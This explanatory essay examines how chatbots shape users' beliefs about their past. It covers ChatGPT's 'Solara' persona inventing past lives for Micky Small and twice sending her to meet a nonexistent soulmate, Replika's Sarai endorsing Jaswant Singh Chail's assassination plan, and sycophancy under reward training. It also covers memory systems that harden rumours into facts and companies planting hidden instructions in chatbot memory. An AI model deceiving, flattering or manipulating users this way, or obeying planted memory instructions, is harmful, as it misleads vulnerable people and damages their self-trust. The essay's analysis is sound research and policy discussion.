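In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, that she had lived many earlier lives and had shared 87 of them with a soulmate she was about to meet. In the experiments on chatbots and memory, researchers told the system to mislead people, but nobody appears to have planned what ChatGPT told Small. Her case raises the question of whether a system can manipulate someone's beliefs about their past without anyone intending it.

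### From screenplays to past lives

Small started using ChatGPT to outline screenplays while she was studying for a master's degree. By April 2025, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she had used it almost daily for about a year and a half. That month, she asked it how long they had been working on stories together. She says it answered a year and a half, but that it thought they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), an NPR report, quotes another message that Small remembers from the same period: "I have been with you through lifetimes, I am your scribe."

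Small thought this was crazy, but she already believed in past lives and wanted to know more. ChatGPT, which now called itself Solara, told her that she had been a French cabaret singer and an Egyptian priestess. It also said she had run a feminist bookshop in 1949 with her soulmate, a woman named Aven. Small recalls in the podcast episode *Artificial intimacy* (FT Tech Tonic, 2026) that the two had supposedly lived around the corner in a house with a fig tree. ChatGPT told her that Aven was now a Hollywood producer, and that they would make Small's television series together and win an Emmy. It produced a spreadsheet of their future salaries. Small was soon talking to it for ten hours a day or more.

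ChatGPT told Small to meet Aven on 27 April, just before sunset, by a bench in a coastal nature reserve. She visited the reserve beforehand and found no bench, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the evening of the meeting, she asked whether Aven was really coming, and it replied, "I am absolutely sure." She waited until half an hour after sunset. When she asked from her car what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara persona and apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life. Then it resumed the persona and told her that Aven hadn't been ready.

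The second meeting was set for 3:14 p.m. on 24 May at a Los Angeles bookshop. Small sat facing the door, holding her phone and a card for Aven. When nobody came, ChatGPT told her that Aven could still be real. This time Small stopped believing it. She wrote that it had done this to her more than once, and it replied, "I led you there twice."

Small reread the conversations to work out what had happened, and discussed it with her therapist. She now moderates an online support group for people with similar experiences. She still uses chatbots, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels herself being drawn in.

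Reporters have seen the chat logs and quote the passages about past lives, the promises about Aven and the final apology. The account of how the story began comes from Small. She told Bond that she never prompted any role play, and Bond doesn't mention the question about how long they had worked together. The two versions are compatible, since that question was not a request for past lives, but it is unclear how much ChatGPT produced unprompted before she encouraged it. The reports also give her supposed age as 42,000 in one place and at least 12,000 in another, though ChatGPT may well have given both figures.

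On her website, *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*, Small describes herself as an "AI Emotional Safety Strategist" and offers a free email course. This work gives her some reason to stress the chatbot's role, but she is also frank about her own. She told Bond that ChatGPT had reflected what she wanted to hear and expanded on it, and said, "So I was engaging with myself."

### What changed in her beliefs and choices

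Before April 2025, Small believed in past lives in general. ChatGPT described specific ones to her, and she came to believe she had lived them. These beliefs were autobiographical, although about an unusual kind of past. The podcast's presenter says that ChatGPT was "helping her to remember" these lives, but none of the reports describes Small picturing the bookshop or the fig tree as a memory. Like most of the people who came to believe that egg salad had made them ill, she seems to have believed in the events without remembering them. Her belief wavered, and she repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the story was true.

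Small had wanted a partner and a television career long before this. ChatGPT attached those wishes to a woman who did not exist and made them seem about to come true. Small then acted on them by scouting the nature reserve, dressing up for the beach, and going to the bookshop even after the first meeting had failed. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can change someone's beliefs, hopes and choices, though none of the reports suggests that her values changed.

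It is also hard to tell how much the past lives contributed. They gave Small a reason to think that a stranger would turn out to be her wife, but she might have gone to the beach because of the promise alone. She could test the promise by turning up, but she had no way to test the story about 1949. Small gave up both when Aven failed to appear for the second time, though Bond describes her as still believing in past lives.

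### Delusions that a person and a chatbot form together

To explain how such beliefs develop, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that a person and a chatbot can form delusions jointly. She uses "delusion" loosely, for beliefs, memories and stories about oneself that have lost their grounding in reality, whether or not a psychiatrist would make a diagnosis.

Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can extend across a person and the objects or people they think with. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the job that brains do for other people. Osler treats this as a matter of degree, so that the more someone uses, trusts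 and personalises a tool, the more fully it becomes part of their thinking.

She then replaces the notebook with a chatbot. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes a museum that doesn't exist. If it also shows him a generated photograph of himself there, he may come to remember visiting. On Osler's view, Otto and the chatbot do the remembering together, so the mistake is in the remembering itself as well as in the chatbot's answer.

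In Osler's other main example, the false belief comes from the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed, and later told him that his plan was wise. Doctors who assessed Chail after his arrest judged that he had psychosis.

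Osler argues that Sarai had two functions. It helped Chail record and develop his plan, as a notebook might, and it seemed to be somebody who shared his reality. People rely on each other for this kind of confirmation. Someone who hears a ringing noise asks whether anyone else can hear it, and a couple remembering a holiday fill in details for each other and confirm that it happened that way. A chatbot can also confirm a person's memories of events, even though it did not witness them.

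People develop stories about themselves in a similar way. Someone who tells friends about a break-up learns from the friends' reactions whether he or she really was the wronged party. A chatbot usually knows only what the user has told it, so it has little basis for disagreeing.

Small's case combines Osler's two examples. She began with a belief in past lives and a wish for a partner, and ChatGPT added the bookshop, Aven and the date on the beach.

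### The simpler explanation

A less philosophical explanation is that ChatGPT was sycophantic because its developers had trained it to please people. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like". On this account, ChatGPT told Small a story she would enjoy and said yes when she asked if it was true.

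Sycophancy can also be frightening. Paul Hebert, a semi-retired technology worker who appears in the same podcast as Small, began to suspect that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was monitoring him. When somebody else collected his pizza, ChatGPT told him this was a sign that the company was watching him, which confirmed his fear even though he didn't want to hear it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Small was using, and later wrote that the update had "aimed to please the user" by flattering them, validating doubts and fuelling anger. But ChatGPT sent Small to the bookshop almost a month after the withdrawal, so the update cannot be the whole explanation.

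Sycophancy explains the beginning of the story less well if Small is right that she hadn't asked for it. ChatGPT had been working on her screenplays for a year and a half and may have carried on as if writing fiction. Small blames a change that month that let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. The fiction explanation would also fit its apology, which included the line "Maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you." A character just accused of betrayal might plausibly say that, so the line isn't good evidence that the system knew it was lying.

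Osler's account and the simpler one mostly explain different things. Training to please helps explain what ChatGPT wrote, while Osler's point about confirmation helps explain why Small believed it. If confirmation matters, false claims should be more convincing in a conversation than on a page, and they were in the experiment where people discussed a news article with a misleading chatbot.

None of this requires the belief to extend across a person and a machine. In the bookshop, Small stopped believing in Aven while ChatGPT was still defending the story, which is easier to describe if the belief was hers alone. Osler accepts that readers can reject distributed cognition and still agree that chatbots affect people's sense of who they are, and that position seems to fit this case better.

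Osler also wonders, more speculatively, whether Sarai's confirmation helped Chail act on his delusions, since psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Small acted on her beliefs twice. However, none of the reports says that she had a psychotic illness, and ChatGPT had given her a time and a place, which would make almost any belief easier to act on.

### Manipulation without intent

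*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation can use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine them into one definition, because each is hard to measure or has awkward exceptions.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward that the system receives in training. For influence on people, Carroll and colleagues look for a causal path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a change in the person. With a chatbot trained on human approval, the path would be:

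reply → what the person believes or feels → approval → reward

ChatGPT probably had an incentive of this kind to please the people who rated its answers, but that doesn't mean it had one to send Small to a beach. A system trying to keep her approval over several months would have had good reason not to promise a meeting that could not happen. The promises look more like a result of training that rewarded replies for how people reacted to them at the time.

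Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require a mind like a person's. One test they describe is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Something similar happened in Small's conversations. ChatGPT moved the meeting when there was no bench, and it gave an excuse and a new date when Aven failed to appear. But a program that was only continuing a story would also have fixed gaps in the plot, and one with a steady plan would be unlikely to have admitted in between that the meeting wasn't real. Researchers would need to rerun the model under varied conditions or examine its internal workings to decide between these explanations.

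Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Small knew that she was talking to a chatbot, could read everything it wrote, and knew that it was urging her to believe in Aven. She didn't know that it had no information about Aven or 1949, and that its assurances were therefore not evidence. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance count. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the system to steer the user towards an objective hidden from them. Small's case might not qualify, because nobody has identified such an objective, unless winning her approval counts as one.

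The last feature is harm, for which Carroll and colleagues cite a test that compares how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. Small lost much of two months and was devastated twice, but she also says the conversations gave her companionship and a sense of purpose. She would very probably have been better off if ChatGPT had just kept helping with her screenplays, so the case counts as harm by this test, though nobody can say exactly what those months would have been like.

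Whether ChatGPT manipulated Small therefore depends mainly on whether manipulation requires intent. If manipulation is influence that works through a fault in how someone forms beliefs, the case qualifies. Small told Bond that the more the chatbot emphasised certain things, the more she felt they might be true. Repetition and reassurance had taken the place of evidence, and would have done so with or without intent. Deception, however, requires a deliberate attempt to create a false belief, and nobody has shown that there was one.

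Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent would include accidents, such as a system that does something manipulative once while trying out actions at random. That is a fair objection to calling a single odd reply manipulation, but it applies less to two months of assurances, especially as the founder of the Human Line Project, the organisation behind Small's support group, has heard more than 400 similar stories.

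A company can also be responsible for manipulation that it didn't want. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that people can manipulate others without realizing it if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told FT Tech Tonic that the company had built tools to detect excessive validation but apparently hadn't put them into practice, and that the tools constantly flagged problems in an affected user's transcripts. OpenAI responded that it evaluates all its models for sycophancy before release. If Adler is right, one could reasonably argue that the company was reckless, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

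### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation, and Article 5(1)(a) covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, two months before Small's story began. She lives in California, so the more useful question is how the article would apply to a European user with the same experience. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only if a case meets all of the conditions. The table follows the wording in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

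| Condition | Would a case like Small's meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes |
| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, as deceptive techniques |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Probably, through the effect |
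| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Uncertain |

The word "purposefully" makes the second condition hard to apply. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act became law, proposed interpreting the word with the same idea of intent that Carroll and colleagues use, which would exclude incidental influence. On that reading, a regulator would struggle to show that ChatGPT's techniques were purposefully manipulative. The techniques weren't subliminal either, because Small could read every message.

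Deceptive techniques are easier to establish. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines define them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of deception because it doesn't require intent. ChatGPT's statement that Aven existed "in a body" was false, and Small went to the beach and the bookshop because she believed it.

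Harm is the most doubtful condition. Under the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, significant harm includes sufficiently important effects on a person's physical health, psychological health or finances. Small describes panic and grief, and needed her therapist's help, but the reports mention no lasting illness or large financial loss. A regulator might have a stronger case with Hebert, who closed his curtains and feared for his life. It could also argue that the system was reasonably likely to cause such harm to someone, even if a particular user recovered.

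The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) include a similar example, in which a general-purpose chatbot might use manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. Its provider should take proportionate steps beforehand to prevent this, such as safer design and technical safeguards, but only to the extent that the harmful behaviour is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible. Under the guidelines, regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

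The guidelines aren't binding. EU countries had until August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the ban, and anyone affected can now complain to one of them. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI might have argued that it could not have foreseen a chatbot inventing past lives for a screenwriter and sending her to meet someone from those lives. After so many similar reports, a provider would have a much harder time arguing that today.

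## Assistants that keep the record of a user's past

ChatGPT has information about what its users told it last spring. This makes its statements about their recent past much easier to believe than its claim, made without any information about 1949, that Micky Small had run a bookshop that year. A user who has generally found an assistant reliable and has half forgotten a conversation may have no particular reason to doubt a false statement about it.

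### From conversation to memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. It was a list of short notes that the system wrote during conversations, sometimes at the user's request. The notes tended to go out of date, and in June 2026 the company began rolling out the replacement described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. A background process combines many past chats into a general account of the user and revises it over time. When the user asks a question, ChatGPT selects whatever seems relevant and uses it in the reply.

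OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Kumari's *AI memory explained* reports that Apple, Google and Meta are introducing features that similarly use people's emails, messages, photos and calendars.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, type in corrections, and sometimes open the chat or email behind a particular reply. According to OpenAI, the summary may leave things out, and the list of sources might not show everything that shaped a reply. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original information in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note that ChatGPT made from it. Google added a memory summary to its assistant Gemini in November 2026. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) reports that users can check when Gemini added or changed an entry, which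 should help if they disagree with it.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. An assistant could fail such tests by overlooking something it should have used, so the figures don't measure how often it makes false statements about people.

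### How false statements get in

Some false statements begin as inferences. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT's older memory system, donated by 80 people. Only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember something. A language model compared the notes with what users had written, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported note, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana". The guess was reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. Some of the unsupported notes came from uploaded files that the rating model couldn't see, so ChatGPT probably invented fewer than 4% of the notes.

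Summarising can make something temporary look permanent. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 7,051 notes about 766 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found that ChatGPT had recorded some passing symptoms as ongoing conditions, such as "a persistent dry cough", but don't report how often. A user who read that note a year later might conclude that she had been ill for most of the winter.

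Both audits cover the older system. The newer one updates its entries, and OpenAI gives the example of changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has gone home. But if a user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the same update could record a trip she didn't take.

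Systems also lose information. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a companion agent called Lita that wrote 402 observations about the people it talked to. It could keep only three in each category and discarded 73.6% of the total. A software flaw prevented it from identifying the best-supported observations, so its picture of each person depended largely on which ones happened to be kept.

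Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied what happens to casual remarks when memory products store them. In one test, a user mentioned in passing that a colleague called Alice had "made admin last Friday". The memory product mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Alice was not an administrator, but an AI system that controlled access to files gave her access she should not have had when it received records like this one.

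Kwon describes this as turning a hedged remark into a confident fact, but none of the five remarks in this test contained a hedge such as "probably" or "I think". They lost the context that would have shown that somebody had only mentioned the promotion in passing. A smaller test of another product, Zep, is better evidence that memory systems remove doubt. Zep turned 11 of 12 rumours into flat statements, but none of the 12 claims that contained "probably".

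This can cause trouble even when nobody says anything false. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, updated their records only if the correction came up in the same conversation. Otherwise, they kept the old fact without marking it as out of date.

Kwon invented these scenarios, and they concern a third party, so they don't show how often assistants make such mistakes about their own users. But the same process could reduce "I suppose I never really wanted to be a lawyer" to "User never wanted to be a lawyer". That would remove the user's uncertainty, the most informative part of the sentence for someone trying to work out what she values.

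Other people can also alter an assistant's memory on purpose. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, reports that Microsoft's security researchers found that 31 companies had hidden instructions for chatbots behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions were to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. An assistant that followed them might later tell a user that she trusted a company she had never heard of.

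*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests how memory systems extract, update and use information, found that errors build up from one stage to the next.

### Ideas people wrongly remember as their own

A reliable record would be especially useful for work that people have done with AI, because people are bad at remembering who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person came up with 40 short ideas, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again using a chatbot for half. A week later, the participants saw their sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording were their own or made with AI support. The table shows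 the estimated share of correct answers.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Random guessing would have been right half of the time, so the 37.7% means that people who put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually later claimed the idea as their own. People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

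These look like source-monitoring errors. The test showed participants the finished sentence but not the original idea, so someone who recognised her own writing could easily infer that the idea was hers too. Her confidence would not have helped her spot the mistake, because people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 when they had written up a chatbot's idea.

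Participants also said they had worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had seen before. In the AI condition, they had to copy text from the chatbot and could edit it only by deleting parts. In ordinary use, people often rewrite a suggestion or combine it with their own, which probably makes its source even harder to remember.

Forgetting who suggested a way to reduce plastic waste is unlikely to affect anyone's values. It could matter more if someone asked a chatbot for reasons to leave a religion and later remembered those reasons as her own. She might take them as evidence of a conviction she had reached by herself. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this, but choice blindness experiments show that people can shift towards opinions they wrongly believe they expressed. The chat log would show where the reasons came from if it was accurate and she looked at it.

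### Authority over a shared history

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) is mainly about what follows when only one side has such a log. It defines memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one party to a relationship is much better able to record, retrieve and combine the shared history, and can therefore choose how to use and interpret it. Ordinary relationships limit this power because both people forget. Forgetting also makes it easier to forgive and to change, since nobody can bring up every embarrassing thing a friend once said.

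One of their examples is an AI financial adviser that reminds a user she regretted her impulsive purchases last January. The reminder may be accurate and helpful, but the adviser has also chosen which purchases to mention. If it never brings up the ones she was glad she made, she could come to think of herself as reckless even though everything it told her was true.

The imbalance becomes more obvious in a dispute, when a company can present its archive as objective evidence and dismiss the user's account as a failure of memory. Dorri and Zwick argue that this can become gaslighting, which means leading a person to distrust their own memory or judgement. In the extreme case, the system gives a distorted or selectively edited account, supports it with logs that look authoritative, and leaves the user doubting herself. They stress that the company has this power even if it never abuses it.

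Their argument is conceptual, and they have no data on how users react. They also tend to describe AI memory as literal preservation, which fits a chat transcript much better than the summaries that assistants make from it. The use of summaries weakens their claim that the company has the more accurate memory, but it makes the problem of authority worse, because a user may trust a summary as if it were a transcript.

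Users can often read the transcript too, as ChatGPT's users can with their old chats, so the imbalance is partly one of effort. The assistant can search hundreds of conversations in seconds, while the user would have to know which one to open. Dorri and Zwick recommend giving users equal access to the records and limiting how long companies keep them. These proposals conflict slightly, because a company that deletes old conversations also deletes the evidence a user might need to correct the assistant's summary.

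### A past shared with someone who has died

A deadbot is a chatbot that imitates a dead person. If a deadbot of a user's grandmother describes an afternoon the two spent together, the user can't check the account with her grandmother, as she usually could with another assistant's account. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month, most of them to talk to a dead relative.

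The users shaped these characters heavily. One woman left out anything about her grandmother that might shame the family. Another told the bot when it didn't sound like her father, and said she would gradually forget how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. A man whose bot played his uncle attributed its forgetfulness to his uncle's age.

The woman who had protected her grandmother's reputation, a 29-year-old whom the researchers call S17, showed the bot an old photograph. The bot replied that the day had been windy and that S17 had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

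The bot almost certainly had no information about the scarf unless S17 had supplied it. But the story was plausible, came with a real photograph, and portrayed her as a caring granddaughter. Accepting it would mean accepting a claim about her own past and character as well as her grandmother's. When interviewed, she did not remember the scarf and had no settled belief in it, so this is a case of uncertainty rather than false memory.

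Li and Lan conclude that old and new memories can blur over time. Their evidence is what users said about themselves, and they had no independent record of the events. They recruited people on social media who were mostly positive about the technology. Another participant said that talking to the bot had strengthened her precious memories of her grandmother, and she may well have been right, since repeated conversation can strengthen true memories as well as false ones.

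### When to believe the log

S17 had little reason to trust the bot over herself. When an ordinary chat log contradicts a person's memory, deciding which to trust is harder, but a simple calculation can help.

Suppose Ana remembers telling an assistant last spring that she wanted to turn down a promotion, but the assistant's log shows that she wanted to accept it. Without the memory or the log, she would have thought either answer equally likely. Her memory for such things is right 80% of the time, and an honest log is right 98% of the time.

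Her memory favours "turn down" by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The log favours "accept" by 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. If the two make mistakes independently, the odds that the log is right are:

49 ÷ 4 = 12.25 to 1

12.25 ÷ 13.25 ≈ 92%

Ana should therefore be about 92% confident in the log, however clearly she remembers something else.

Now suppose that the company would prefer her to think she wanted the promotion, perhaps because it sells a course for new managers. Let *r* be the chance that the system shows "accept" whatever she said. If she did say "accept", the log shows it with probability 0.98(1 − *r*) + *r*. If she said "turn down", the log still shows "accept" with probability 0.02(1 − *r*) + *r*. Her memory makes "turn down" four times as likely, so the evidence balances when:

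0.98(1 − *r*) + *r* = 4 × [0.02(1 − *r*) + *r*]

0.98 + 0.02*r* = 0.08 + 3.92*r*

*r* = 0.90 ÷ 3.90 ≈ 23%

Above 23%, Ana should believe her memory. The log becomes much less convincing well before that point:

| Chance that the system shows the preferred answer regardless | Confidence Ana should have in the log |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 23% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |

An honest log is so rarely wrong that even a small chance of rigging can account for most of its possible errors. This applies only to entries that suit the company. An entry of "turn down", which would have gone against the company's interests, would still have counted as 49-to-1 evidence.

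The 23% also depends on how accurate Ana's memory is. If it were right 95% of the time, she should stop deferring once the chance of rigging passed about 3%, but if it were right only 60% of the time, she should keep deferring until the chance reached about 66%. Memory was at the weaker end in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. Among people who had written the sentence themselves, 92.4% correctly claimed an idea that was theirs, but 62.3% also claimed one that was the chatbot's. Remembering such an idea as one's own therefore supports that claim by a ratio of only about 3 to 2, the same as for a memory that is right 60% of the time.

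The figure of 98% is more plausible for a transcript than for an assistant's summary. Dash and colleagues' ratings suggest that about 91% of ChatGPT's older notes were at least reasonable inferences. If Ana took 91% as a rough guess at the summary's accuracy, her confidence in the summary should be about 72%, even with no chance that it was rigged. Even a perfect transcript records only what she typed. If she wrote that she wanted the promotion, she may have been trying to talk herself into it.

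### Self-trust without an independent check

Self-trust is a person's default reliance on their own memory and judgement. Everyone needs it, because nobody can check every memory before using it. Ana's confidence in the log also depends on self-trust, since she thinks the log is accurate because she remembers occasions when it was right. If reading the log convinced her that her memory was worthless, she would lose much of her reason for trusting the log.

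In practice, people may not notice this. Each time the log contradicts Ana and she gives way, she may count it as another failure of her memory, even though the log is the only evidence that she was wrong. If her estimate of her own accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the chance of rigging she should tolerate rises from 23% to 66%. A dishonest system could therefore make itself harder to doubt by persuading her that she is forgetful. The misleading chatbot in the experiment with articles lowered people's confidence even in their true memories.

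An independent source would break this circle. When Kwon gave three AI models an accurate staff directory as well as the false memory about Alice, none of them mistakenly granted her access. Ana could look for an email to her sister about the promotion or ask a friend what she said at the time.

Asking the assistant again would add little, because it would consult the same record. A second assistant might not be independent either. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a Google tool that lets people copy the memories another company's assistant has stored about them into Gemini. If ChatGPT had recorded a trip that never happened, Gemini could report the same trip. An assistant that agrees with Ana may also be flattering her. CJR reports research in which memory made chatbots more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Access to the original conversation is more useful,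 especially if it is stored in a way that shows whether anyone has changed it.

It would also be a mistake for Ana to distrust every log. If she always believed her memory, she would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 2% if she always believed an honest log. Similarly, when Kwon told AI models not to trust their memory, they stopped making mistaken decisions about access, but only because they refused to decide at all, even when the memory was correct.

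People also have their own reasons, apart from any company's influence, to prefer one version of the past, as did the woman who wanted to forget her father's sternness. Accurate logs can correct memories shaped by such preferences. They can also expose an assistant's mistakes, as Small found when she reread her conversations with ChatGPT.

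## Changing someone's past compared with persuading them

An assistant might misreport what a user wrote and tell her that she wanted the promotion last spring. She then considers what that implies about her and draws a sensible conclusion herself. Nobody has pressured her, and her reasoning may be sound, so it isn't obvious how this differs from persuasion. Since the 1990s, philosophers have debated a more extreme case in which someone changes a person's values directly. Changing one detail of that case makes the difference easier to see.

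### Ann and Beth

In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has decided, after years of careful reflection, that she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so brainwashers secretly replace Beth's competing values with Ann's overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work. On reflection, she approves of her new way of life as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers.

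Historicism about autonomy is the view that whether a value is a person's own depends on how they came to have it. Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History* that historicists appeal to "psychological twins" like Ann and Beth because the two now have the same mental structure. If Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, the difference must lie in their pasts.

A value can be a person's own even if she acquired it in a strange way. Roughly, Mele holds that it is not her own if the way she acquired it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and left her stuck with it, unable to get rid of it or weaken it much. These capacities include assessing and revising her values, and identifying with them after informed, critical reflection. Beth can still reflect on her new values, but Weimer points out that brainwashers could make them so central that she uses them to judge everything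 else and seldom judges the values themselves.

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, held that moral responsibility depends on a person's present psychology, specifically on whether they want to be moved by the desires that move them. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, illustrates this with Frankfurt's willing addict, who would take his drug whatever he thought about his craving but is glad to have it. He may be to blame for taking the drug, while an addict who hates the same craving may not be. Frankfurt applied this view to manipulated people too, writing in a passage quoted by Mele that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Whether someone is morally responsible is not quite the same question as whether a value is their own, but the two debates share most of their arguments.

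Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt by pointing out that everyone's first choices come from a character that genes, parents and chance gave them. If free will required control over that character, nobody could have it. Cyr discusses a story by Greg Egan in which a man called Mark receives a brain implant modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can adjust his tastes and even choose whom to fall in love with. He eventually decides that he isn't so different from other people, who also have to make a life out of what their ancestors left them.

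A later version of Mele's case suggests a reply. In this version, Beth recognised that she had been a selfish and somewhat cruel teenager, and worked hard to become one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately hardened himself against guilt. The next day she murders a neighbour, George, without reservation. Unlike Chuck, Beth had no say in becoming a murderer. A young child has no say in its character either, but nobody has erased a character the child had built for itself.

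Some of Frankfurt's allies worry that if people's histories affect whether they are responsible, then determinism would mean nobody is responsible for anything, since earlier causes would determine everything people do. Mele tests this by adding a small chance that the brainwashing fails. Beth still doesn't seem responsible for killing George, so determinism can't be what excuses her.

Talbert disagrees about Beth. On his view, if she maliciously injures someone after the manipulation, she shows that person ill will, because she treats her own desire as more important than their safety. Her victim can reasonably resent that ill will, whatever caused it. But someone who agrees with Talbert about Beth can still condemn the psychologists, because whether her values are her own is a separate question from whether someone wronged her by implanting them.

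### False memories instead of new values

The psychologists leave Beth's memory intact, and Mele notes that this helps explain why she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill George. She can remember being someone who would never have considered it. A planted past instead leaves a person's values alone and changes the memories she consults when she thinks about those values.

Suppose the dean's team gives the easygoing philosopher from Mele's original case false memories of two years. In one, she worked twelve hours a day and was happier than ever. In the other, she cut back to spend time with friends and felt bored and ashamed. She wakes up with her old values. Over the following weeks she thinks about how to live, recalls that she has tried both ways, and concludes that philosophy should come first. She considers objections and answers them sensibly. Eventually she has the same values as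 Ann, and they don't surprise her because she knows how she arrived at them.

None of the experiments on food or political attitudes produced a change nearly as large as Beth's. Her example is useful because she reasons well from false premises, whereas bad reasoning and false premises usually occur together.

On Frankfurt's view, the new values are clearly Beth's own. They would probably also pass the test Matheson proposes in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*. On that test, a mental state belongs to a person if it is part of a coherent set of psychological states or partly grounded by one. Matheson explains coherence in terms of narrative, and Beth has a very coherent narrative about how she came to put philosophy first. This is awkward for the theory, because the dean's team wrote the most important parts of that narrative.

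Mele's version of historicism does not clearly give a different answer. Beth used her capacities for self-control to change her values, and she could presumably change them back if she learned the truth. However, her reflection was not informed. In another thought experiment, Mele describes an ideally self-controlled agent whose beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about everything that concerns him. A historicist could say that Beth fell short of this ideal. But people honestly mistaken about their past fall short too, so falling short doesn't explain what the dean's team did to her.

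### Which account of manipulation fits

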